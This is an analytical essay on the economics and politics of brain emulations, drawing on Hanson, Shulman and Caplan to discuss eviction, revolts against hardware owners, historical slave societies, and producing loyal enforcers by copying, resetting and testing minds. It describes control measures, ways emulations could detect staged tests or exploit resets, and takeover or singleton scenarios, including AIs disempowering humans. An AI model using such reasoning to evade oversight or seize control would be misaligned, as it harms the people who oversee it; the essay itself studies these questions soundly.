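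Owners face the same pressure. Ada presumably wants power for the sake of something else, such as a mansion, a good life for her grandchildren or the pleasure of giving orders. Anything she spends on these slows her growth. An owner will fall behind if he sacrifices growth to be kind to his emulations, or if he torments them when they could be working. The owners who do best over hundreds of periods may be those who want little except more hardware.

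But selection works much faster on workers than on owners. A lawyer who is 5% less productive disappears as soon as her landlord finds a better tenant. An owner whose wealth grows 2 percentage points more slowly than his rival's still has 29% of their combined wealth after 50 periods. He can survive being sentimental or mildly incompetent for a long time, unless his costs are so high that a price war ruins him.

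Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the general danger an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Gradually the hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming.

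Rich societies today keep plenty of customs that don't help them compete, and Assadi argues that rapid technical change may be protecting these customs from competition. The practice best suited to one technology often doesn't have time to spread everywhere before the next technology arrives. Emulations would have less of this protection if, as Hanson expects, their population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware for them.

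Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, and humanity survives long enough to have one, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

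If each of these has a probability of 70%, an evolutionary future is at least 34% likely. The figures are invented, and Assadi's aim is to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility. To bring the lower bound under 1%, they would have to think each safeguard was about 80% likely to exist if the earlier ones failed.

Coordination sometimes works without a government. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Owners of data centres could similarly agree to limit copying or to pay more than subsistence wages. But every owner would gain by secretly running a few more emulations than agreed, and rivals couldn't see this the way fishers can see a boat in the wrong place,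 although electricity use might give them some idea.

A strong defensive advantage would let an owner ignore his competitors. Assadi mentions the idea that a group could compete ruthlessly until it was safe and only then start living by its own values. Ada could try this by living frugally until no rival could attack her or buy her out. This would work only if she still wanted the mansion after putting it off for thousands of subjective years.

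A world government could forbid the practices that competitors feel forced to copy. But Assadi warns that it might become an unusually stable global tyranny, because a state with no rivals can stagnate without falling behind. Such a state could afford the slow speeds, resets and constant checks that a price war would make too expensive for Ada. If emulations asked for a single government to protect them from competition, they might also remove the last thing that could bankrupt their owner.

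### New owners, same position

If the bank can't run the data centre cheaply enough, it will sell to somebody who can. Dan might buy it and later lose most of his wealth to a thriftier rival. None of these changes gives the emulations control of the machines they run on, and they can't buy out the new owner because they earn only subsistence wages.

Lending Cleo the money to buy a machine doesn't change this by itself. Until she repays the loan, the lender can repossess the machine, just as a landlord could evict her. If she repays it, nobody can outbid her for her place. But as better lawyers drive down the price of contracts, she may not earn enough to replace the machine when it wears out.

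To be safe from them, she needs income from something other than her own work. At a rent of 60 cents an hour, each machine she rents out earns her 10 cents an hour after costs. Five would cover the 50 cents an hour it costs to run her own, so with six machines she could live without working again. Her tenants would be other emulations, quite possibly copies of the lawyer who put her out of business, and she would have to evict any who fell behind on the rent.

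## Eviction, revolt and whether property would be respected

A hardware owner who evicts millions of emulations has to expect some of them to resist. Yudkowsky raised the problem in November 2008, in a comment on a post by Hanson that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson had described an economy in which emulations do most of the work and their owners grow very rich. Yudkowsky pictured ordinary humans milking and trading a population that was smarter, much faster and far more numerous than they were, with all the usual human drives. He wrote that it "does not seem historically realistic" for the emulations to tolerate this for more than a week.

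At 1,000 times human speed, that week would last 19 years for the emulations, so Yudkowsky was allowing them a long time to lose patience. He also assumed they would be smarter than humans, because he thought anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient could also improve their minds. His remark is less convincing if the emulations are a million people of ordinary intelligence who only think faster.

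Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich, and what social science this was based on. Shulman replied in Yudkowsky's place that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering a minority that was richer than its neighbours. The Armenians of the Ottoman Empire were such a minority in many towns. But the Ottoman government organised that killing, and the Armenians, unlike the owner of a data centre, had no switch that could stop their attackers.

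### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman then developed the remark into an argument in *“Evicting” brain emulations*. In his example, millions of copies of a woman called Alice live in one of Google's server farms and work as programmers, all specialising in the same language. A new language replaces it, and copies of a man called Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the same work for less. The Alices can see that Google will soon evict them all. Shulman asks whether they would accept eviction, or use politics, violence and anything else that might get them enough capital to stay alive. They could seek allies among all the other emulations who also expect to be evicted.

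Set out premise by premise, the argument runs like this.

1. Most emulations earn only a subsistence wage.
2. Better templates and newly trained copies keep pushing the existing workers below it, and owners evict those who can't pay.
3. The workers foresee this, so most of the population expects to die fairly soon.
4. The power to act, by politics or by violence, often follows numbers, ability and access to weapons more closely than it follows legal title.

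The emulations will probably take the owners' property unless the owners can reliably make them obey, by force or by controlling their motives.

Emulations could ruin human owners without killing anyone. Shulman points out that dividing wealth equally would be enough, because in an economy where emulations live at subsistence, an equal share wouldn't feed a human.

The forecast of subsistence wages comes from competition among copies, and the rest of the argument is weak without that forecast. If wages do fall that far, the workers would almost certainly notice. The claim about power is more doubtful. Shulman's example is an emulated army, which would have weapons. The Alices have numbers and ability, but they run on machines that others can turn off, so they would need to take over the controls or find allies outside.

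The rebels would also need a way to support themselves after the revolt. Suppose, as before, that a machine rents for 60 cents an hour, of which 50 cents covers its costs, and that the new language has cut the value of an Alice's work to 40 cents an hour. If a million Alices seize the building, they stop paying rent, but each still costs ten cents an hour more to run than she earns. They can cover the loss by renting half the machines to Bobs, at a profit of ten cents an hour each. Half a million Alices would then be evicted, unless all million agreed to run at half speed, which would still be much better for them than what Google was offering.

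### If the owners can make them obey

Shulman makes an exception to his conclusion for emulations that reliably obey, but he argues that this case is just as dangerous. For human owners to keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario, whole lineages would have to submit regularly to what Shulman calls genocide, while nearly everyone else expected the same treatment. Anyone who can get that kind of obedience can also use obedient emulations to build a singleton. So either the emulations expropriate the owners, or one of the owners, or a government, could use the same methods to take over from all the rest.

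Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, expects owners to copy the most robot-like people they can find and keep them as docile slaves, according to Hanson's post *Caplan Debate Status*. Such slaves would not revolt, but owners who had them would be in a very good position to conquer their neighbours. Hanson rejects this forecast, saying that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers aren't especially productive. Caplan concedes that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive, but he considers the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists a powerful counterexample.

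Hanson therefore has to explain why emulations with ordinary personalities would let themselves be evicted. In his reply to Shulman, the post "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" in his collection with Yudkowsky, he lists six ways to avoid revolts without slavery.

| Hanson's suggestion | What it does about the Alices | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fit hardware with trackers that can find and disable it | They can't run off with a machine they owe money on | They gain control of the trackers |
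| Bring in better versions slowly | There is no obvious day on which to revolt | A rival who hires Bobs at once has lower costs |
| Keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate sites | They find it harder to plan | Fast emulations have to be close together to work together |
| Train each lineage in several trades | Alices who do accounts survive | The programmers still lose their places |
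| Train people who have never revolted, even in simulated revolts | The likeliest rebels never get the job | A patient rebel recognises the simulation |
| Let other copies of the same person own the machines and pull the plug | They face an owner who thinks as they do | She takes their side |

Hanson didn't know which of these would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would. Shulman agreed that such methods could sustain Hanson's scenario, and said his point was that the scenario therefore relied on powerful means of control. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use the same means to set up a singleton. Hanson wouldn't give a probability without a model of how such a regime would arise. He said that lenders can already repossess cars and employers can check whether an applicant has a peaceful work history, and that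 neither ability comes close to producing a totalitarian world government.

Hanson has the better of this exchange as far as tenants are concerned. A switch that stops an Alice works whether or not she is loyal, while conquering a country with emulations requires them to do difficult work well for someone else's benefit. An owner could easily have enough control for evictions and far too little for conquest. But somebody has to run the trackers, decide who goes and deal with resistance, all at the emulations' speed. If emulations do these jobs, the owner needs their obedience in just the sense that worries Shulman. His dilemma is really about the enforcers. (See *Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying*.)

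Shulman also had reason to think the temptation is growing. Competition between tribes and states used to stop anyone from imposing a policy on the whole world, but the number of independent jurisdictions has been falling. He expected a leading power to consider using an early advantage in emulations to end the competition before it lost its lead.

### Each group fears being next

Hanson made a more general reply in 1994, long before he met Shulman's argument. He wrote that most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if they could coordinate. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because blond people might be the next victims and no one knows where the killing would stop.

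The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law could protect a weak minority from much stronger neighbours. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. To break the law safely, a plotter has to recruit allies who together hold most of the power before anyone reports him. Those he approaches risk punishment just for keeping quiet, and the more of them he approaches, the more likely it is that someone will report him. Even if he succeeds, his followers then belong to a smaller group in which everyone has just seen that robbing a minority works, and many of them must expect to be in the minority next time. This doesn't depend on kindness, so it could restrain minds with less sympathy than humans have, and emulations of humans would presumably have that sympathy as well.

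The fear of setting a precedent restrains people who expect the present rules to keep them alive. Short people, for example, have comfortable lives that a general breakdown of law would put at risk. But an Alice who is due to be evicted on Friday already knows that the rules won't protect her, and if Shulman is right about wages and turnover, most emulations don't expect the rules to keep them alive either.

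A plot would also be easier if there were few lineages. According to the post, three parties who together hold as much power as everyone else would have less trouble organising a takeover than millions of people would. Hanson thought that copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. If each lineage acted as one, the plotters would need to win over only a few dozen parties. Hanson suspects that lineages may be too quarrelsome for this, but he is then relying on their quarrels rather than the law to prevent a takeover.

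The same post also warns about clear dividing lines between groups. When a line is obvious, people can guess which side everyone else will take, so they can coordinate without conspiring in ways that somebody could punish. An attack across such a line also sets less of a precedent, because it looks like a special case. If emulations robbed the humans, for example, they could tell themselves that nobody else was in danger, since no other group would be so plainly different from the rest. The post proposes blurring the line with many kinds of mind and plenty of trade and friendship between them, and above all not giving humans and emulations different laws.

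Hanson gave similar advice in 1994. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and his examples included rebellions by slaves and other sharply segregated classes. He therefore wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought it might be a mistake to banish them to space, the sea or the attic, and an especially bad one to tax them very heavily or treat them as property.

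A data centre with one human owner and a million emulated tenants is an almost completely segregated society. If the owner follows Hanson's advice, his tenants will have outside friends, savings and customers who would miss them, and will be less inclined to kill him. But they will also have places to send saved states and people who might cut the data centre's power on their behalf. Isolating them would strengthen his technical control but give them more reason to want him gone. To have the peaceful society Hanson describes, he would therefore have to give up much of the control that earlier owners lacked.

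### Agreeing to die beforehand

Hanson also replies that every copy will remember agreeing to the bargain before the copying took place. Like his contract lawyer, the template agrees only if she thinks her copies' lives will be worth living, even with eviction.

In the debate with Shulman, Hanson added that people in poor societies have often accepted terrible things. He listed mass slavery, the killing of unproductive slaves and old people, starvation and even genocide, and said that people with ordinary personalities had put up with all of them in cultures that mostly weren't totalitarian. He thinks people learn to accept their own deaths where life is given little value. He may be partly right, but it isn't clear how many of the victims accepted their fate and how many were simply too weak to prevent it. An Alice would be in better condition to fight than a starving peasant, because she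 is in perfect health and at full speed until the moment she stops.

Hanson also expects selection to change how emulations feel about eviction. He wrote in 1994 that some people would hate to make a copy that will probably run out of money. Others would think the copy's end no worse than getting drunk at a party and forgetting the evening, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. Lenders would favour the second group, whose copies would soon far outnumber those of the first. This seems right for a copy that works for one afternoon, but a copy evicted after a calendar week at 1,000 times human speed would lose 19 years of her life, perhaps including a marriage.

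She may therefore regret the bargain, and the owner can't use her earlier consent to hold her to it. Shulman raised a related problem when Hanson said that possible people would prefer a short life to none if they could take part in the deal. Shulman answered that possible people can't take part in deals. The template can agree to one, but it is her copy who has to leave on Friday.

Lenders would have some hold over the copy through her relatives. Hanson suggested in 1994 that they could refuse to lend to anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend only to a lineage as a whole. If the copies of Alice in one building revolted, copies of Alice everywhere would find it hard to borrow. That would be a serious threat to a copy who cares about her lineage, unless she expects the whole lineage to become obsolete.

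### Paying them to leave

An owner could also make eviction less terrible. Hanson mentions that lenders might have to guarantee emulations a minimum retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world. Suppose an Alice's present life is worth *V* to her, retirement is worth *R* and deletion is worth nothing. If a revolt succeeds with probability *s* and failure means deletion, she does better by revolting when

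*s* × *V* > *R*

If the owner offers no retirement, *R* is zero and even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. If she values retirement half as much as her present life, she needs a better than even chance. An owner with a good security system could probably keep her chance below that.

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so such a retirement would be very cheap. An Alice who retires from 1,000 times human speed to human speed needs a thousandth of the hardware, so a million retired Alices would take up 0.1% of the data centre. If the owner replaced his entire workforce every week and the data centre stayed the same size, retired workers would occupy about 5% of it after a year. If the data centre doubled in size every month, as Hanson guesses the economy might, they would never occupy more than about 0.6%. Memory would be an extra cost,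 because a slow mind needs as much storage as a fast one.

Hanson expects cultures that can avoid such guarantees, with only rare revolts, to have a substantial competitive advantage. By these figures the advantage would be small, and a single revolt that stopped the data centre for four days would lose 1% of a year's output. An owner in a price war might still skip the guarantee, but he would be risking his whole business to save about half a percent.

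The weak point is that the Alices might not believe the owner. Once they retire, each day they experience lasts nearly three years for the workers around them. They can't strike, because they no longer do anything useful, and they can't react in time if the owner or his successor decides to reclaim the space. Retired human investors are in the same position, since they are also slow and unproductive and live on a promise that faster people could break.

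### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that humans who can no longer compete with machines should care mainly about whether the machines are law-abiding enough to respect property. He compares this to having to leave your country and choose another to retire in. You would want people you liked, low prices and protection from theft and violence, but you wouldn't much mind what the inhabitants thought about life in general. If the machines keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, a human's retirement income could buy "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch.

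Hanson briefly mentions two exceptions. Newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law that protects you, and they might revolt if they were very unhappy. The Alices are very unhappy newcomers. Hanson's comparison with a pleasant country abroad works for emulations who prosper under the law, but a different argument is needed to show that those about to die under it would respect property.

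One commenter on the post objected that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the people at the top from cheating. Laws that keep the peace must therefore include effective ways to prevent centralised power, whether human owners or machines would hold it. If the substrate owner can break the law whenever he likes, his tenants have little reason to think of the law as theirs.

Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* argues for enforcing retirement and bequest contracts strictly and uniformly, so that faster descendants might keep old promises. These contracts would then be tied up with everything else that depends on contracts, and people who wanted to rob the old would hesitate because enforcement might start to unravel elsewhere. A commenter objected that "a little bit of hyperinflation" could wipe out all the old wealth. The fear of breaking contracts wouldn't prevent that, because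 every contract would remain formally intact.

Emulations who invest would have a more immediate motive to oppose confiscation. Some would own shares and others would manage funds for humans, and both groups would lose money if confiscation became normal. They would be a minority if most emulations live at subsistence, but the rich ones could make up for their small numbers in a fight by paying for guards and to run faster. Human owners might be safe as long as robbing them would frighten the richest emulations. But this fear would protect property in general, and the investors might not object if one of them took an unpopular human's data centre.

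Fast emulations would also have to respect human property for a very long time by their own clocks. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 on terms that ran for 200 years, and both cities eventually received it. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 200 years in about ten calendar weeks. A human who wants to live off his investments for thirty calendar years needs those emulations to respect them for thirty thousand of their own, and no system of property has lasted nearly that long.

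Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal game theory to defend a version of Hanson's view for AI systems. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. As a remedy, they propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. This ought to suit emulations, who have human reasons to want property. But property rights give a person something to lose only if she can acquire property, and the Alices spend everything they earn on rent.

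### Sparta

Yudkowsky, Shulman and Hanson all appeal to history, which includes at least one small ruling class that held power for centuries over people who hated it. Sparta conquered neighbouring Messenia, probably in the eighth and seventh centuries BC, and forced its inhabitants to farm the land for Spartan citizens. These workers, and others like them nearer Sparta, were called helots. Sparta ruled Messenia for some three hundred years, until about 369 BC.

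Herodotus says that 5,000 Spartan citizens marched to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC with seven helots each, or 35,000 helots in all. These figures describe an army, not the whole population, and historians disagree about the real ratio, but they agree that helots greatly outnumbered citizens. Around 464 BC, after an earthquake, many helots revolted. They held out on Mount Ithome for years, until the Spartans let them leave the region under a truce. Most descendants of the helots who stayed behind were still helots a century later.

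The Spartans worked hard to keep control of the helots. Citizens trained as soldiers and left farming and trade to others. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not be a religious offence. Thucydides says the Spartans once invited the helots to name those who had fought best for Sparta, and promised to free them. About 2,000 came forward, put on garlands and went round the temples. The Spartans then secretly killed them, because they thought the first to claim freedom would be the first to rebel. Some historians doubt the story. If it's true, the offer was an early version of Hanson's simulated revolts, though the Spartans could run the test only once.

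Sparta is good evidence that a large, resentful majority need not win soon. The helots outnumbered the Spartans and resented them for three centuries, but they had no outside army to help them until Thebes beat Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC, invaded and freed Messenia. By then Sparta had few citizens left. Xenophon reports that even during the invasion, more than 6,000 helots signed up to defend Sparta in return for their freedom.

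The Spartans were in a stronger position than the owner of a data centre in several ways. There were thousands of them, better armed than the helots and just as fast, while the owner is one man who runs a thousand times slower than his workers. Farming also needed little supervision, so the Spartans didn't have to trust helots with anything like the running of a computer. And Sparta needed the helots on the land, where a family could expect to stay for generations, so they largely didn't face the threat of eviction that is central to Shulman's argument. The owner does have an advantage the Spartans lacked, because he can stop his workers by turning a switch. But even if he ruled for as long as Sparta did, measured in his workers' time, less than four months would pass for him.

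### Saint-Domingue

The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 465,000 enslaved people in 1789 by its official figures, along with some 31,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour, many of whom owned slaves. That is about eight enslaved people for every free one, close to Herodotus's ratio at Plataea. But this majority won its revolt, which began in August 1791. By January 1804 it had ended slavery, defeated Napoleon's army and founded an independent state.

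Planters in the colony treated lives as expendable, much as Shulman fears. More enslaved people died than were born, and in the late 1780s planters replaced them by buying tens of thousands of Africans a year. Workers could see that their owners found it easier to replace them than to keep them alive. Hanson can fairly reply that this was a segregated slave society, the kind he warned would produce revolts. So the case supports both his advice about integration and Shulman's point about desperate people, and it is evidence mainly against the view that owners can ignore both.

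The free population was also unusually divided. After the revolution in France, whites fought one another and the free people of colour over who should have political rights. Spain and Britain joined the fighting in 1793, and Spain armed rebels who had been fighting France. French commissioners in the colony, short of soldiers, declared the slaves free that summer, and the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout its colonies in February 1794. Competition among those at the top gave the rebels weapons, allies and legal freedom, so a hardware owner with rivals would have more reason to fear a revolt than one without.

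Emulations would lack some of the rebels' advantages. People in Saint-Domingue could burn the cane fields, retreat to the mountains and grow their own food, whereas emulations would die if they burned down their data centre. Yellow fever killed a large part of the army that Napoleon sent in 1802, including its commander, and it's hard to think of anything that would do the same to an owner's allies. But a million copies of Alice would understand one another perfectly, while most of the enslaved people had been born in many different parts of Africa and often had no first language in common.

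Haiti's revolt succeeded, but in 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former planters, in return for recognising Haiti's independence. Haiti's government agreed to pay. Emulations who took over a data centre would likewise have to deal with whoever supplied its electricity, and the supplier might insist that they pay the old owner.

The planters had some warning. In *The Making of Haiti* (1990), the historian Carolyn Fick describes a meeting on 14 August 1791, about a week before the rising, at which some 200 delegates from plantations across the northern plain agreed on a plan. A few conspirators set a fire too early and revealed the plan under questioning, but most planters didn't take it seriously. They may have found it hard to believe who was involved, since many of the delegates were slave drivers, whom the planters had picked to keep the others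 at work.

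## Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying

Nobody can control a country or a plantation alone, so every ruler needs enforcers. Those enforcers can turn against the ruler, as slave drivers did in Saint-Domingue. In October 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at dinner. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

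Caplan (2008) quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought that a statesman who antagonises public opinion will fail, whether he is an autocrat or elected. David Hume's narrower claim, from the eighteenth century, is easier to defend. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers like men, by their opinion.

Like a king, the owner of the data centre needs guards, and his must run as fast as the million emulations they watch. If he could find one person who would never turn on him, he could fill every post with copies of her, whereas a king with one perfectly loyal guard still has to hire the rest.

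### One tested mind, copied

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how to do it.

1. Choose a template. The best candidates combine skill at the work with suitable values and a relaxed attitude to their own deletion.
2. Test copies of her with psychological examinations and staged situations, and watch the software while she responds.
3. Save her in the state that passed, and make as many copies as there are posts. They all start with the same motives and loyalties.
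4. Let each copy work for a short time, then delete it and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

The last step is meant to prevent value drift, the gradual change in what a person cares about as she has new experiences. A guard who spends twenty years among discontented workers may come to agree with them, but one who is replaced by a fresh copy after a week has much less opportunity to do so.

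Copying also makes testing a candidate far more informative than a job interview. If copies of her face *n* separate temptations and none gives in, the owner can be 95% confident that her chance of giving in to a temptation of that kind is below about 3/*n*. After three million staged revolts without a defection, that limit would be about one in a million. If each test took an hour of her time, a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed could finish them all in about 11 seconds. But the tests have to differ, since the same mind in the same situation will tend to do the same thing. The owner also learns little about temptations he hasn't thought of.

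Shulman thinks enough people would accept deletion for this to work. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which doesn't require keeping any particular copy alive. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. As Shulman notes, the survey asked only about a person's successor, whereas a guard would have to be replaced by a sister copy who doesn't remember the guard's week. Others might regard deletion as death and still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

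Shulman also expects superorganisms, whose members accept deletion in this way, to do well in business. They could save a worker's state when she is most alert, run a copy from it for each short task and then delete the copy, which might multiply output several times. They could test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best pupil. They could also limit their own copying, which would keep their pay above subsistence without an enforced cartel agreement. These advantages could let them outbid ordinary emulations for hardware until they made up most of the population. A country that banned them might fall behind within weeks.

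A government could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies made from one saved state, and could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that it could use the copies to ban weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal constitution, as well as to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

In his war example, either of two powers could destroy the other completely by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the attackers are ordinary, self-concerned people, each faces a 90% chance of death, so they probably won't attack. If they are a superorganism, they can replace the lost members once they have built new hardware with the spoils, and the loss is no worse to them than an ordinary day's deletions. The example applies much less well to a human who owns a superorganism, because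 he also has a 90% chance of dying and has no copy to replace him. He could more safely use its members' courage inside his own building, for example by ordering guards to cut the power to the room they are running in.

Shulman also thinks that copies could make peace easier to keep. Two states that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology could each send copies of their own ruling lineage to joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every inspector would see what the others see and could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. Regularly resetting the teams to a saved state would keep them from remembering either side's military secrets. Enough agreements of this kind could join many superorganisms into a singleton, and Shulman thinks emulations might want one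 to escape endless competition.

The guards in these examples are loyal to the aims of their superorganism, but the owner wants guards who are loyal to him. A commenter on Hanson's reply to the paper pointed out that the content of the shared values matters much more than the fact that they are shared. A million copies who all believe that the individual comes first are no use as an army. An owner who tests only for willingness to die for a cause might staff his police force with a million copies devoted to someone else's cause.

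### What one shared mind would cost

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thought that Shulman had underestimated how hard it is to enforce shared values. He based this on evolution and human organisations so far, where successful systems have often enforced shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share their aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a small firm gets more loyalty from its people than a nation can.

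He suspected Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small file that is easy to install everywhere. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with everything else it has learned. If so, copies' values may change as they adapt to different jobs, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

Forcing every emulation to stay close to one saved state avoids drift but sacrifices innovation. Suppose a thousand copies of a guard go to a thousand posts, where one becomes very good at spotting forged accounts and another at calming people down. It may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The owner would then have to make one of them the next template and lose the skills of the rest, or use a generalist who is worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson points out that evolution and culture have long been fitting people into loyal teams, so selecting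 for even greater loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Shared values also don't guarantee coordination. Two guards who would both die for the owner may disagree about whether an order came from him, and plotters can escape while they argue.

Hanson also doesn't think that most of the gains require shared values. Property, contracts and trade have long moved land from farmers who used it badly to farmers who used it well, even when the losers faced starvation. Agreeing before the copying to be evicted afterwards takes much less devotion than joining a superorganism. Emulations need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by other lineages, and once courts enforce those rights, applying them among copies of one person takes little extra effort. Hanson grants that copies of one highly trained person may fill a whole occupation and find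 it a bit easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason to expect the same across a whole civilisation.

This is a good reply as a forecast about the economy, but it does less to reassure the owner's workers, because he doesn't need guards who can run an economy. If he keeps one guard for every hundred workers, and each runs on a machine that costs 60 cents an hour, the guards add about 0.6 cents to the hourly cost of each worker. An owner might pay that even in a fairly fierce price war. One guard per worker, as in Shulman's most intrusive example, would double the hourly cost of each worker to $1.20. Contracts can't replace the guards, because he wants the guards partly to enforce contracts.

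Hanson's point about adaptability is a more serious problem for the owner. Suppose each guard serves for a week of her own time, or ten minutes of calendar time, before a fresh copy takes over. If the owner saved the template on a Monday, the guards who start work the following Monday have missed 19 subjective years. They don't know the current slang, who has married whom or how the new software works. He can let one copy catch up and save her as the new template, but catching up could change her loyalty, so he has to test her again. Updating the template often risks drift, but if he doesn't, his guards will soon be trying to police people they can't understand.

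Regular resets also help plotters. If a plotter fails to win over one guard, she can try another argument on the next, who is the same person and remembers nothing. Hanson described this kind of trial and error as a way to break an emulation's will, but here prisoners use it on the guard. Good records would help the guards, though at a thousand times human speed the records would soon exceed what any guard could read in a week.

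### Slaves who do as they are told

Caplan's forecast that owners will keep docile slaves involves a cruder kind of obedience. In July 2016 Caplan defended it in five steps.

1. Most people won't see emulations as human, and neither will the law.
2. At first, humans will decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Slavery will be available to anyone who finds it profitable.
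3. Apart from morals and law, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much they can do. This applies especially if employers can choose docile people to begin with.
4. Copying provides that knowledge. An employer can run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten the rest with horrible pain if they achieve less.
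5. Humans will stay in control, because kindness gets more expensive as the economy grows and people bred for docility are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan doesn't consider this forecast gloomy. He thinks emulations wouldn't really be conscious, so humans would be "fabulously rich and safe" and nobody would suffer. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he wrote that slave-owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them docile, and he called emulation a quicker way to get the same result.

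Hanson (2016), in *The Future of Slavery*, replied that owning someone can be split into separate rights over her pain, her actions and her income. Slave owners took full control of all three mostly for simple work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. In complex jobs, where slaves could do a lot of damage or had to use their judgement, owners more often left them some discretion, rarely hurt them and let them earn something for themselves. Other owners let slaves work off a debt or buy their freedom. Hanson expects emulations to do complex jobs that are easy to sabotage, so he thinks full control would seldom be the most profitable arrangement and a free worker in debt would usually do at least as well as a slave.

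He also found no sign that docility is especially valuable. Historical slave prices show that buyers paid more for men, for artisan skills and for a guarantee that the slave wouldn't run away, but he found no data on docility. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which is most closely associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says he used dozens of articles on productivity for his book and found no claim in them that robot-like or tortured workers do best in modern jobs.

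The two also disagree about how emulations would begin. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so in *Caplan Debate Status* he concludes that the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He thinks they would be highly paid volunteers from a world that forbids slavery. But he concedes that attitudes could change later, and that a single enslaved worker could then supply copies for every job in which slavery is profitable. Goodwill toward the first volunteers would therefore not protect later emulations if the law stopped protecting them.

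In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called Hanson's historical review too quick and some of its statements wrong. Hanson had written, for example, that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted almost a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The higher figure weakens the suggestion that slavery always stayed marginal, though it doesn't show that slaves were good at complex work.

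The speed of emulations is a problem for Caplan's fourth step. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on his post, pointed out that a human owner who checks on his workers once a day sees them once every three or four years of their time, about as often as a shipping company saw sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Fast managers would do thousands of years of work between inspections. McCluskey doubts that slavery has ever worked well under such conditions, and he expects emulated managers to sympathise with their staff.

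The owner could copy overseers as quickly as workers, but the docile slaves Caplan describes would be bad at the job. A guard who obeys out of fear will obey anyone who can hurt her, which may include a burglar who has broken in. The owner needs a guard who refuses orders from everyone else, even someone with the right password, and selecting for docility would tend to eliminate such people.

Caplan (2008) argued in *The totalitarian threat* that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. An owner who can choose anyone as the template for his enforcers doesn't have to transform anybody, and he may feel that he can trust copies of himself to serve his interests.

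### The owner as his own guard

An owner who wants loyal enforcers could use copies of himself as guards. The 2025 forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considered how far someone could trust a faster emulation of her own brain. The post was mainly a proposal for making advanced AI safe, but the owner would face the same question about his copies.

The post's author distinguishes two claims. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from. For example, an emulation that came to rule the world would protect its original and give that person a good life. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that an emulation can serve its original almost perfectly. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not of others.

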